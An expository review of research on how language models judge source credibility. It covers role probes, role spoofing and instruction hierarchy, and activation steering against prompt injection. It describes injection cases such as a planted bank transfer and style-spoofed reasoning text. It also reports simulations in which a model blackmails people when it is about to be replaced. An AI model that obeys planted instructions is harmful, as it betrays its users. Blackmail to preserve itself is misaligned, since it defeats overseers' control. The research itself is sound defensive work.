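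The main comparison changes only the analyst's message. The shortest version gives the estimate alone. A fuller version adds a plausible method (18 months of sales data on 2,400 accounts) and a 95 percent confidence interval of 46 to 52. The impossible version keeps the method but narrows the interval to 48.97 to 49.03. A sample of 2,400 leaves an uncertainty of about two points either way, so an interval that narrow would need a sample in the millions.

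The flaws in the other threads are harder to see. The marketing experiment ran the campaign in 7 of 14 regions, and there are 3,432 ways to choose those 7. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/3,432, or about 0.0003, but the analyst reports 0.00003. In the disease thread, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between two kinds of data that are too noisy to correlate above about 0.75.

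To measure how much a model relied on the analyst, Pradhan and Goley defined the Source Preference Index,

SPI = (ŷ − c)/(a − c),

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other three. In the thread above, c is 82.3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's interval suspicious in one such thread and then settled on "around 52-55%". Taking the midpoint, 53.5, the index is (53.5 − 82.3)/(49 − 82.3), or about 0.86. A model that ignored the analyst would score 0, one that copied the analyst would score 1, and one that averaged all four figures would score 0.25.

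The table gives the average index when no other source sided with the analyst. It also shows how often each model identified the specific flaw when given only the analyst's message to review for statistical problems.

| Model | SPI, valid statistics | SPI, impossible statistics | Flaw found, venture capital | Flaw found, disease | Flaw found, marketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 100% | 96% | 15% |
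| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 100% | 97% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 95% | 93% | 1% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 100% | 20% | 23% |

Most of the analyst's influence came from the description of the method. Adding valid statistics to the description increased that influence, and adding impossible statistics instead increased it about 74 percent as much. A model has no good reason to trust the analyst more when the message contains impossible statistics than when it contains none. It could reasonably keep trusting the rest of the analysis, since an impossible interval might be a typing error.

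When the analyst described a real statistical technique that didn't suit the task, the message influenced the models hardly more than the bare estimate did, so jargon alone was not enough to sway them. Recognizing that a technique doesn't fit a problem is at least partly a judgment of substance, so it is a little unfair to say that these models are swayed by how a source sounds.

The 74 percent figure also averages over subjects in which the models behaved differently. Pradhan and Goley calculated each source's share of the total influence on the estimate by measuring how far the estimate moved when that source switched between a high and a low figure. In the venture-capital thread, the analyst's share with Claude Opus was 60 percent without statistics, 72 percent with valid ones and 60 percent with impossible ones. For Claude Sonnet the shares were 44, 66 and 44 percent, and for GPT-5.4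 they were 45, 62 and 46. All three could find this flaw reliably, and on this measure they gave the impossible interval essentially no credit, while the other three models gave it some. The measure is rough because it doesn't hold the level of agreement among the sources fixed.

In the marketing thread, impossible statistics worked as well as valid ones. The models could rarely find the flaw even when asked to look, so the problem is missing knowledge rather than a failure to use it.

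The disease thread is the best evidence for Pradhan and Goley's claim. Five of the six models usually named the flaw when they reviewed the claim in isolation, yet in all six the analyst had a larger share of influence with the impossible correlation than with the valid one. Even here, the review prompt may make the models seem to know more than they do. The models criticized every claim they reviewed, including all the valid ones, and a reviewer who objects to everything will often mention the real flaw.

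The pattern was similar when the models were asked to name a source instead of giving a number. With impossible statistics, they named the analyst as the most credible source in 76 to 100 percent of threads, compared with 7 to 36 percent for the bare estimate. In the venture-capital threads, though, Opus trusted the analyst less when the message had impossible statistics, choosing the analyst 52 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent when the message had no statistics.

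Models that could write out their reasoning seldom questioned the statistics. Sonnet did so most often, in 29.4 percent of the venture-capital threads, and still endorsed the analyst in 48 percent of those cases. Opus questioned the correlation in 1.7 percent of the disease threads. The automated judge that classified the reasoning missed some milder doubts that a human reader noticed, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher.

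Other signs of credibility hardly mattered. Disclosing a conflict of interest moved the index by 0.018 on average, and presenting the partner as senior had no measurable effect. Adding a plausible method and valid statistics to the bare estimate moved it by 0.445. Liao and Cao found that a publisher's name could outweigh an article's sourcing, but in these threads an unknown analyst with a method often outweighed a famous bank without one. The seniority test was weak, however, because it changed details such as a mention of an investment committee meeting, and the partner offered only a gut feeling either way.

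This doesn't show that the models' estimates were wrong. The company is invented, so it has no true retention rate. An analyst with 2,400 accounts may also well know more than a partner who is guessing.

### Reading method and validity from the activations

Pradhan and Goley next looked for these distinctions inside Qwen and OLMo. They computed one direction from the difference in mean activations between suitable and unsuitable methods, and another in the same way from valid and impossible statistics. They took the activations at the last token of the prompt, mostly in layer 8 of 64. To check that a direction wasn't specific to one subject, they computed it on one kind of thread and tested it on another.

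The method direction transferred well, with scores of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, where guessing gives 0.5. The validity direction scored 0.52 and 0.56. A more flexible probe did no better on validity.

The method direction also passed several checks for shortcuts. The unsuitable descriptions were shorter, but removing length from OLMo's activations lowered the score only from 0.92 to 0.79. A classifier that counted technical terms did not transfer across subjects, because descriptions of suitable methods contained fewer of these terms than descriptions of unsuitable ones in two subjects and more in the third. The models therefore seem to represent something like whether a method suits its task, in a similar form across subjects.

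When the analyst's message appeared alone, the validity direction seemed to transfer much better, scoring 0.87 in Qwen and 0.88 in OLMo. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the models can represent numeric validity but suppress it when several sources compete.

These isolation scores are less impressive than they look. They use

separability = max(AUC, 1 − AUC),

where AUC is the usual probe score. A probe that gets every case backwards has an AUC of 0 and a separability of 1. This happened in Qwen when a direction learned from the disease messages was tested on the other two subjects: it ranked every impossible statistic as valid and every valid one as impossible. Averaging Qwen's six ordinary scores gives about 0.40, which is below chance. The probes may have been reading some feature of the numbers, such as long strings of zeros, that goes with impossibility in two subjects and not in the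 third.

"Suppressed" is also too strong for what happened with several sources. In OLMo, a validity probe trained and tested on venture-capital threads scored 0.995, so the activations still distinguished the impossible interval from the valid one. The researchers did not find a general direction for "these numbers can't be right". Such a direction may never have existed, or the information may have stayed at the tokens of the analyst's message, well before the last token of the thread.

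The method direction can be decoded, but Pradhan and Goley did not steer along it or exchange coordinates, so nobody knows whether it controls the estimate. Its signal also weakened as the models reasoned, and the scores had fallen to 0.64 in Qwen and 0.71 in OLMo by the end of the written reasoning.

The two parts of this ability seem to develop differently during training. Pradhan and Goley tested four stages of OLMo, from its first training on example answers to the end of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. The gap in influence between suitable and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the gap between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06. Instructions to check the statistics didn't solve the problem, because they tended to lower trust in valid statistics too.

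### When other sources agree with the analyst

To find out how the analyst's wording reaches the estimate, Pradhan and Goley used causal tracing, mainly in Qwen. They added noise to the input vectors for the analyst's description, which changed the model's estimate. Then they restored the original activations at chosen tokens, one layer at a time, and measured

recovery = (restored − noisy)/(original − noisy).

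Each term is the average first digit of the estimate, weighted by the model's probabilities. If noise raises the value from 5 to 8 and a restoration lowers it to 6, the recovery is (6 − 8)/(5 − 8), or 67 percent.

Restoring the description's tokens worked best in the lower layers, and restoring the last token worked best from about layer 50. The description's influence apparently moves to the last token around that layer. The recovery curves were nearly the same for valid and impossible statistics, which suggests that both affect the model through the same tokens and layers. Recovery is measured as a fraction of the total effect, so similar curves don't mean that the two effects are equally large.

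Pradhan and Goley also measured the analyst's influence more directly, by how far each component's output favored the analyst's figure over the others'. This support rose when the analyst's method was suitable and fell when it was unsuitable, but changed very little when impossible statistics replaced valid ones. Feed-forward blocks contributed four to eight times as much as attention heads.

Noise in the description had a large effect when the analyst was alone and almost none when two other sources agreed with the analyst. The researchers call this a consensus gate. It also appeared in OLMo, though less strongly.

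A gate may not be needed to explain the result. Suppose the bank and the client company switch to 48 and 45 while the partner stays at 85. The average of the other three falls from 82.3 to 59.3, so its gap from the analyst's 49 shrinks from 33 points to 10. The description can then change the answer much less, even if the model trusts the analyst exactly as before. Pradhan and Goley warn against comparing the index across levels of agreement for this reason, and much the same problem affects the tracing. A model that follows Bayes' rule would also give less weight to one source's credibility once two others had given similar figures.

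All of the tracing skips the model's written reasoning by starting its answer for it. This shortcut is reasonable because behavior was similar with reasoning switched off, but the tracing can't show what happens while a model reasons. Qwen was also the least swayed of the six models, with an index close to that of a simple average.

### Trustworthiness without statistics

In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026) studied 1,400 first-person accounts of buying things that readers had rated for trustworthiness. They trained a separate probe on each attention head of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best probes classified 66.5 percent of the accounts correctly in Llama, 61.8 percent in Qwen and 66.9 percent in Mistral.

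These scores are low, and choosing the best head inflates them. Llama has 1,024 heads, and the test set contained about 280 accounts. If half of the accounts were trustworthy and every probe were guessing, the best of 1,024 independent probes would still get close to 60 percent right. But the scores rise and fall in a fairly orderly way across layers, so there is probably a real signal, though it is weak.

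Yeo and colleagues also trained probes for what the writers had reported about their own experience, and those for fairness, certainty and the writer's own responsibility did well. The researchers take this as evidence that the models represent trust in a way that resembles human psychology. However, being able to decode both trust and these reports doesn't show that the model connects them. The trust ratings also record only how trustworthy an account seemed to its readers. Nobody checked whether the purchases had gone as described, so even a perfect probe would measure readers' impressions.

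How trustworthy a style seems can also depend on who is using it. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* found that people rated empty but spiritual-sounding statements as more credible from a scientist than from a spiritual leader (4.34 versus 3.69 on a seven-point scale). Models rated the spiritual leader higher in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt format. When the researchers rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, keeping them just as empty, the models' ratings shifted in the scientist's favor, largely because the spiritual leader's ratings fell. The models were rating how well the wording fit the speaker, much as Qwen and OLMo responded to how well a method fit its task.

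### Style as a sign of who is speaking

Models also need to know who is speaking in order to decide which instructions to follow. Developers usually want them to follow an instruction hierarchy, an idea that later work credits to a 2024 proposal by Wallace and colleagues. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) writes it as

system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool,

where ≻ means "outranks" and history is the earlier conversation. Special markers around each message indicate its role. The same paper points out that no message is an instruction or data in itself. An email that a tool returns is normally just information, but in another context the same words can amount to a request that conflicts with the system's rules.

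Models follow this hierarchy unevenly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* tested eight models on pairs of conflicting instructions, placed either in separate system and user messages or together in one user message. Moving an instruction to the system message made three models more likely to follow it and three less likely, and made little difference to the other two. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 open models on tasks such as choosing a tool or a place to save a file. Every model, with reasoning on or off, followed a policy in the real system message less often than the same policy in a user message that merely called it the operator's. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. When two conflicting lines shared a message, models followed the first 72 to 95 percent of the time.

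A model's behavior alone doesn't show whether it has misidentified who is speaking or knows who is speaking and disobeys. Ye and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases with role probes. They took ordinary web text and placed each passage, unchanged, inside the markers for five roles: system, user, tool output, the model's private reasoning and the model's answer. They then trained a linear probe to identify the role from the model's activations. Because the words were the same in every role, the probe could learn only the markers' effect on the activations.

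The researchers then applied the probes to real conversations. In one about gardening, the probes gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85 percent of being reasoning. This fell to 83 percent when all the markers were removed. When the whole conversation was placed inside user markers, it was 85 percent, and the probability of it being user text was only 2 percent.

They repeated the test in each of four models, using user messages from 200 conversations. The probes still gave text written in a user's style a 76 to 88 percent probability of being the user's when it was inside tool markers. The probes had no chance to learn style, so style must move the activations in much the same direction as the markers do, and by more.

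Models can give text that imitates a trusted role some of that role's authority. Ye and colleagues hid the same harmful request in web pages and varied how it was presented. Before the model wrote anything, they used a probe to measure how strongly it represented the request as coming from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the model complied 2 percent of the time in the group with the lowest probe scores and 70 percent in the group with the highest.

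Presentation could affect compliance in other ways, for instance by making the request sound more urgent. The perceived role still predicted success among presentations that claimed the same role, which partly addresses this concern. A second experiment comes closer to a causal test. The researchers reworded text that imitated a model's own reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the style. Its success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent, and its average probability of being the model's reasoning fell from 79 to 29 percent. They did not change the perceived role directly in the activations, so style could still have affected compliance in some way other than through the perceived role.

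In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted role probes to two newer models to score how much outside text resembled a system message. The scores distinguished successful injections from harmless text at 0.82 in a Qwen model and 0.80 in a Gemma model. For failed injections, the figures were 0.63 and 0.76. This supports a link between perceived role and injection success, although the difference in Gemma is small. A measure of how far attention had shifted away from the user's task distinguished successful injections better, at 0.95 and 0.89.

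### Do models track anything besides style?

Ye and colleagues' probes don't quite establish their claim that a model can't distinguish text that sounds like a role from text that actually has that role. A linear probe reads one direction per role, and the model could also represent the true role along another.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results when they asked models who had sent a particular piece of text. Sometimes the content suggested the wrong sender, and sometimes the formatting did. Content misled GPT-5.4 more often than formatting did. Content hardly ever misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but formatting often did. So style is one cue among several, and models differ in how much weight they give each cue, though few seem to rely only on the genuine markers of who sent the text.

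Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, showed that models can represent whether a text is an instruction or data, independently of its form. They asked models either to carry out a short request or to summarize a note containing the same words, with or without quotation marks. The quotation marks appeared with one of these tasks in training and with the other in testing. Probes trained to distinguish instructions from data still scored 0.92 in both Qwen and Llama, while a classifier that used only length, punctuation and similar features did no better than guessing.

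They then took two requests that needed different tools, one for the weather and one for arithmetic, and swapped their coordinates along the instruction direction. In layers 18 to 22 of Qwen, the swap changed the model's choice of tool in 82 to 98 percent of cases. In layers 8 to 16 it never did, although the role was already readable there.

The late effect is odd because both prompts in each pair were instructions. If the direction represented only whether a text is an instruction, the two coordinates should have been about equal, and exchanging them should have had no effect. The direction probably also represents the action the model is about to take, since carrying out a request and summarizing a note are different actions. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment tests sensitivity along the direction and does not isolate role.

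### When style is a fair cue

Judging a source by its style is often sensible, and a busy human reader would do the same. Pradhan and Goley suggest that in published text, sources that use the language of careful analysis are usually better. Published statistics are also nearly always internally consistent, so a model would have gained almost nothing in training from learning to check them. Suppose half of all analysts are reliable, and that reliable ones describe their method in 60 percent of messages and unreliable ones in 15 percent. A message that describes its method is then four times as likely to come from a reliable analyst as from an unreliable one, which raises the probability that the analyst is reliable from 50 to 80 percent.

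The inference works only if unreliable sources find the style hard to produce or don't bother to. If they describe a method in 60 percent of messages, as reliable sources do, the factor falls to 1 and the description is no longer evidence of reliability. A model that learned the old factor would still trust unreliable sources more when they describe a method.

Judging a source by its style also fails when the text contains better evidence. Careful analysts usually report intervals, but that is no longer a reason for confidence once a reader has noticed that the interval is impossible. The disease threads therefore count against the models, while the marketing threads mostly don't, because there the models had little besides style to go on.

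Judging a source by how it sounds is hardest to defend when the model is identifying a message's role, such as user or tool. No reader can be certain how reliable an analyst is, but the software running a model always marks which channel a message came through. Edelman and colleagues point out that a two-layer transformer could identify the role correctly by looking back to the most recent genuine marker. Training on ordinary conversations does little to teach models this method, because users sound like users and tool results look like tool results, so nearly any cue is enough.

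Training a model to ignore one misleading cue may just make it rely on another. Edelman and colleagues trained a small network on simplified conversations, and it first learned to identify speakers by content. Further training taught it to ignore misleading content, but misleading formatting then began to fool it, which had not happened before. Training Qwen3.5-27B to ignore misleading content gave it little protection against misleading formatting, and training it to ignore misleading formatting gave it no protection against misleading content.

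## Can steering make a model usefully skeptical?

A confident tone, a plausible method or a well-known publication can lead a model to accept a claim it should doubt. If a direction in the activations controls how much a model relies on its sources, a developer could reduce that reliance. This would be useful if the model accepted fewer false claims and still accepted nearly all the true ones, since a model could also avoid false claims by rejecting everything.

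### Threshold and discrimination

Suppose a model reads 100 documents, each making one claim, and 10 of the claims are false. The model accepts 95 percent of false claims and 98 percent of true ones. It makes 9.5 errors by believing false claims and 1.8 by rejecting true ones, or 11.3 in total. Steering lowers its trust in every document, so that it accepts 50 percent of false claims and 75 percent of true ones. It now believes 5 false claims but rejects 22.5 true ones, for a total of 27.5 errors.

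The table compares this blanket steering with an imaginary selective method that accepts 50 percent of false claims and 96 percent of true ones.

| | Errors with 10 false claims | Errors with 60 false claims |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11.3 | 57.8 |
| Blanket steering | 27.5 | 40.0 |
| Selective steering | 8.6 | 31.6 |

Blanket steering reduces errors only if most of the claims it causes the model to reject are false. If 10 of 100 claims are false, the model newly rejects 4.5 false claims and 20.7 true ones. If 60 are false, it newly rejects 27 false claims and 9.2 true ones. Steering leaves the total number of errors unchanged when about 34 are false. With fewer false claims, it can still be worthwhile if believing a false claim does more harm than rejecting a true one. With 10 false claims, the harm would have to be at least 4.6 times as great.

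Suppose a model scores each claim and accepts those above a threshold. Subtracting the same amount from every score has the same effect as raising the threshold. The model accepts fewer false claims but also rejects more true ones. Discrimination is how well the scores separate true claims from false ones, and it is commonly measured as the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A uniform shift can't change this probability because it leaves the order of the claims unchanged. To reduce both kinds of error, a method has to improve the scores, either by adding information or by changing the weight given to information the model already uses.

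In a real network, adding the same vector to every document's activations may not lower every score equally, because the later layers are nonlinear. Steering could therefore be either more or less selective than the simple picture suggests. Researchers can find out only by measuring its effect on both true and false claims.

### Turning down trust in six models

Lasnier and colleagues made the most direct attempt to lower trust. They learned vectors from conversations in which a user makes a claim that the assistant can't check. They use a definition of trust from management scholars, who distinguish trust from perceived trustworthiness. Perceived trustworthiness depends on the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity, and the team wrote scenarios for each of these three qualities.

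In an ability scenario, the user may claim to have isolated an electrical circuit and ask for the next step. In a benevolence scenario, someone else may bear the consequences, as when the user wants help writing a complaint about a neighbor and the assistant has only the user's account. In an integrity scenario, the user's story may change partway through, or the user may overrule a correction. In one example, the assistant gives a torque of 13 newton-meters for some engine bolts, and the user replies that the manufacturer has emailed a new figure of 18. The assistant tells the user to use 18 in the trusting reply, but in the distrusting reply it recommends 18 if the updated sheet confirms it and 13 otherwise.

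Claude Opus 5 wrote and screened the 2,000 conversations. The researchers used 1,800 for training and 200 for testing. They also checked 60 of the 2,000 by hand and agreed with the labels about which reply was the trusting one 88 percent of the time.

Training left the model's weights alone and learned one vector for each layer, which the team added to the residual stream at the tokens of the user's last message. For a reply r, let

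Δ(r) = log [p_d(r) / p₀(r)],

where p₀ is the reply's probability without steering and p_d its probability with d times the vectors added. At each step, d is randomly +1 or −1. If T is the trusting reply and D the distrusting one, training minimizes the average of

−log σ(dβ[Δ(T) − Δ(D)]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is 0.5. Suppose that adding the vectors doubles the probability of the trusting reply and halves that of the distrusting one. The bracket is then log 4, or about 1.39, and the loss is 0.41. Vectors with no effect would have a loss of 0.69. When d is −1, the loss falls if the distrusting reply gains instead, so the same vectors learn to work in both directions.

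This loss can fall even if both replies become less probable, as long as the gap between them widens in the right direction. For four of the six models, the team therefore added a term that rewards a high probability for the trusting reply itself.

The models were Qwen3.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 in two sizes each, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, compared steered and unsteered replies to the 200 test conversations. For all six models, it judged the replies less trusting after negative steering and more trusting after positive steering. Its choices matched human judgments in 78 percent of 60 sampled pairs.

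The researchers also tested whether the vectors affect agents that use tools. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, an agent carries out a user's harmless task while a tool output contains a planted instruction. In one case, a list of bank transactions includes a message, written as if from the user, requesting a transfer to another account. Without steering, Qwen3.5-27B sent the money. When the researchers added the vectors at strength −2 to both user messages and tool outputs, the model ignored the planted request and answered the user's question.

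The table shows how often planted instructions succeeded in 944 such cases. It also shows the models' scores on the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with harmless versions of the same tasks. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Injections, unsteered | Injections, −1 | Injections, −2 | Harmless tasks, unsteered | Harmless tasks, −1 | Harmless tasks, −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
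| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.3 | 7.6 | 1.1 | 68.6 | 64.2 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 33.6 | 20.8 | 7.1 | 74.8 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 48.7 | 47.6 | 46.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.0 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 44.8 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 30.3 | 18.4 | 7.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 11.4 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 41.7 | 34.8 | 23.9 |

Steering at −2 made injections much less successful in every model, although Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B already rarely followed them. Qwen3.5-27B improved the most and lost only 4.5 points on harmless tasks, while OLMo-3-7B lost 23 points with almost no benefit.

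At a steering strength of −1, the losses were much smaller in most models, but OLMo-3-7B still lost 12 points. Steering also protected less against planted instructions, and Qwen3.5-27B still followed about one in five. At this strength, the average score on four general tests of knowledge, reasoning and tool use stayed within 2.7 points of the unsteered average.

Letting a model reason in writing before it acts may reduce how much steering lowers its score on harmless tasks. In Qwen3.5-9B, the only model the team tested this way, steering at −2 lowered that score by 5.0 points with reasoning on and 14.6 points with it off.

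### How selective is the steering?

Steering lowered the success rate of injections more than it lowered the success rate on ordinary tool-use tasks. In Llama-3.1-70B, a steering strength of −2 reduced injection success by 73 percent and success on AgentDojo's injection-free tasks by 30 percent, from 28.8 to 20.1. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the corresponding reductions were 81 and 33 percent. At a strength of −1, OLMo-3.1-32B completed as many of the injection-free tasks as it did without steering, and injections succeeded about a third less often.

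This is a kind of selectivity, but it separates instructions from information. To do the user's task, the agent has to believe the listed transactions, whereas an injection works only if the agent obeys it. Steering apparently reduces obedience more than belief. The benchmark doesn't show whether a steered agent would also accept fewer false claims, such as a wrong account balance, while still accepting correct ones.

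AgentHarm allows a closer comparison, because each harmful request has a harmless counterpart. At −2, Llama-3.1-70B's score on harmful tasks fell from 25.5 to 11.2 percent, a much larger proportional drop than on harmless ones. It also refused 70 percent of harmful requests, up from 45 percent. OLMo-3-7B became safer mostly by getting worse at carrying out all tasks. Its scores on harmful and harmless tasks fell by similar proportions, 80 and 76 percent, and it refused harmful requests slightly less often than before.

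Lasnier and colleagues point out that performance on harmless tasks changed little at −1 in most models, so a general loss of ability can't explain the reduction in harmful behavior there. That seems right for the two Qwen and two Llama models but is less convincing for OLMo.

The protection against injections came from steering the tool outputs. Steering only user messages raised the injection success rate in Qwen3.5-9B from 14.3 to 21.2 percent at −2. The researchers suggest that a model that trusts its user less may rely more on its tools. If so, trust in one source depends partly on trust in the others.

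They propose setting trust separately for each source, for example high for a verified user and low for web pages. Suppose the 100 documents with 10 false claims in the earlier example come from a user, and the 100 with 60 false claims come from the web. Without steering, the model makes 69.1 errors. Steering all the documents reduces this only to 67.5, but steering just the web documents reduces it to 51.3. The improvement comes from the developer's knowledge of which channel is less reliable, which the model's scores did not reflect. The steering still applies to every web document alike, so the model rejects some true claims along with the false ones.

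### Distrust, refusal or general caution?

Lasnier and colleagues' vectors are nearly at right angles to known directions for refusal and sycophancy, with average cosine similarities below 0.02 in absolute value in the three smaller models. This is some evidence that steering toward distrust doesn't simply make a model refuse more requests or agree with users less.

This result is weaker than it looks, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular directions can also have similar effects, as the team's separate vectors for user messages and assistant replies did.

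Steering with the other two directions gives better evidence. Neither reproduced the effect of the trust vectors. The sycophancy direction changed most scores by less than 5 points. In Qwen3.5-9B, the refusal direction reduced harmful behavior with either sign, but it also cut the score on harmless tasks from 68.6 percent to 27.4 percent with one sign and 4.8 percent with the other, so it seems to have damaged the model more than it made it cautious.

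The comparison somewhat favors the trust vectors, though, because they acted in every layer and the other two directions acted in only one. A trust vector trained for a single layer worked in the same way but less strongly. At −2, it reduced Qwen3.5-9B's rate of harmful actions in a set of simulated workplaces from 21.0 to 14.7 percent, while the full set of vectors reduced it to 1.7 percent.

In these simulations, the model learns from emails that someone is about to replace or restrict it, and the researchers measure whether it responds with blackmail or other harmful acts. In one version, Qwen3.5-27B resorted to blackmail in 76 percent of 25 runs without steering and 8 percent with steering at −2. Nobody in the scenario asks for blackmail, so the drop can't be explained by the model being less willing to do what others ask. The steered model may give less weight to the emails that describe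 the threat, which would still count as distrust. The vectors could also make the model more cautious about drastic actions in general.

### Steering against a plain instruction

Liao and Cao compared steering against a prompt on the same vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Poorly sourced articles had scored 1.58 under reputable mastheads and −4.21 under disreputable ones. The difference, 5.79, measures how much the outlet's name influenced the model's judgment of these articles.

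To reduce it, they took the sparse-autoencoder feature that was active for the National Enquirer, The Sun and the Daily Mirror, and added its direction at layer 20 while the model read pages from reputable outlets. The score for poorly sourced articles from the reputable outlets fell to −0.76, which changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The gap shrank by 41 percent, and the model kept 75 percent of its sensitivity to the quality of the sourcing.

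Liao and Cao did not steer the pages from disreputable outlets, so the score for those outlets could not have changed from −4.21. They nevertheless cite the unchanged score as part of their evidence that the steering is selective.

Although the model kept 75 percent of its sensitivity to sourcing, the steering, if anything, penalized well-sourced articles more than poorly sourced ones. Good sourcing had added 3.29 to the score of a reputable outlet's article, and steering reduced that to about 2.5. A poorly sourced article lost 2.3, so a well-sourced one must have lost about 3.2, falling from 4.87 to about 1.7.

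The feature seems to represent something about outlets in general. Liao and Cao used it unchanged on four reputable outlets that weren't used to choose it, including NPR and the Associated Press, and it had 61 percent of its original effect. They acknowledge that it reduces the influence of brands as a whole and doesn't correct individual misratings.

A plain instruction to weigh only the evidence in the article and ignore the outlet worked much better than steering. It cut the gap by 89 percent, to 0.65. It also made the model better at telling good sourcing from poor, raising the effect of good sourcing from 3.29 to 8.02, whereas steering had reduced that effect. Poorly sourced articles from reputable outlets now scored −6.67, and adding the sourcing effect gives about 1.4 for well-sourced ones.

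That doesn't necessarily make the model better at judging what is true. Both versions of each article stated the same facts, so the poorly sourced version was no less accurate. An outlet's record is also evidence, and a model that ignores it could do worse on claims that can't be checked from the article. Liao and Cao value the steering for other reasons. A developer can adjust its strength continuously, and it doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

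Other prompts have had mixed results. In Khan and colleagues' tests, telling models not to favor any outlet had little effect. Pradhan and Goley's instructions to check statistics tended to lower models' trust in valid statistics as well as invalid ones, which is close to reducing trust in all statistics equally.

Lai and Huang got the best result so far with a prompt telling models to put their own knowledge first. The models adopted fewer false answers, and their accuracy on true passages barely fell. The passages covered events before the models' training cutoffs, so the models often had relevant knowledge to check them against. The prompt would probably help less with a document about an unfamiliar company or last week's news.

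Prompting seems to make a model selectively skeptical when the model can already make the relevant distinction but normally gives it too little weight. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, could tell whether an article named its sources before it was prompted to use that information. By contrast, the models that reviewed statistics in Pradhan and Goley's study criticized valid and impossible ones alike.

### One strength for every document

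Steering can also push a model toward its documents. In *ContextFocus*, Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for models with outdated memories, such as one that names a former chief executive of Starbucks although the retrieved page names the current one. For each of 1,501 questions, they took the activation for the question with a passage and an instruction to answer from it, then subtracted the activation for the question alone. They averaged these differences into one vector and added twice that vector to the activations in one layer while a model wrote its answer.

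On simple questions with altered passages, steering raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that matched the passage from 35.3 to 70.9 percent and lowered the share that matched its memory from 32.3 to 9.3 percent. One passage stated that the official language of France is Irish. Llama corrected this to French without steering but repeated the mistake with steering.

The study counts the second answer as a success because it is faithful to the context, but a developer who wants useful skepticism would prefer the first. The vector raises trust in the passage whether the model's memory is outdated or the passage is false, so it can reduce errors from outdated memory only by increasing errors from false passages.

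A prompt had nearly the same effect on these questions. When Anand and colleagues presented the passage as something Bob had said and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion", 70.4 percent of answers matched the passage. That prompt is a request to report a view without endorsing it, and steering may have led the model to do something similar. On questions that required several steps of reasoning, steering worked better than the prompt.

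The right steering strength is also hard to find. The table shows results on 1,000 questions as the researchers increased the strength. They counted an output as repetitive if it often repeated the same word or short phrase several times in a row.

| Strength | Answers matching the passage, percent | Repetitive outputs, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.1 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 60.3 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 0.2 |
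| 3 | 57.3 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 24.3 | 52.9 |

The team used a steering strength of 2 for every input because it worked best on average. They note that stronger steering would help with some questions but ruin a small share of the other answers, and they list the fixed strength as a limitation.

Other methods have also had uneven effects across examples. The vector that Lou and colleagues used to favor memory had a large effect on some sets of questions and almost none on others. Removing an attention head could make the model more or less likely to give the document's answer, depending on how coherent the document was. An intervention that lowers trust on average may therefore leave it unchanged or raise it on some documents, and the average won't show which.

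Success rates can also hide why a model behaved well. In one AgentDojo case, a web page told the agent to collect the messages from a company's Slack channels and post them on an outside website. At a steering strength of −2, Qwen3.5-27B did not obey but asked the user whether to follow the instructions. The benchmark counts this as a failed attack, although the agent had not identified the request as suspicious and a hurried user might have said yes.

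### Letting the input set the strength

A natural remedy is to let the strength of the intervention depend on the input. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Shift*, did this with small gates on the feed-forward blocks, where much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen. At each token and layer, a gate computes

g = 2σ(w · h + b),

where h is the residual stream before the feed-forward block, and w and b are learned. The model then multiplies the block's output by g. Before training, w and b are zero, so g is 1 and the model behaves as usual. If w · h + b is −1 for some token, g is about 0.54 and the block contributes roughly half as much. If it is +1, g is about 1.46. In this way, a gate can weaken memory on one input and strengthen it on another.

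The researchers froze the rest of the model and trained the gates by reinforcement learning, with rewards for matching the reference answer and using the right format. The gates made up less than 0.01 percent of the model's parameters. A later version of the paper calls the method SPARK.

Letting the gates vary with the input helped the smaller model much more than the larger one. On three sets of questions, Qwen3-1.7B scored an average of 59.9 without gates, 60.2 with gates that had the same value for every input, and 69.1 with gates that could vary. The corresponding scores for Qwen3-8B were 78.3, 78.3 and 79.2. The side effects were modest, with Qwen3-1.7B losing 1.2 points on a broad exam of general knowledge, compared with 5.1 points after ordinary fine-tuning of all its weights.

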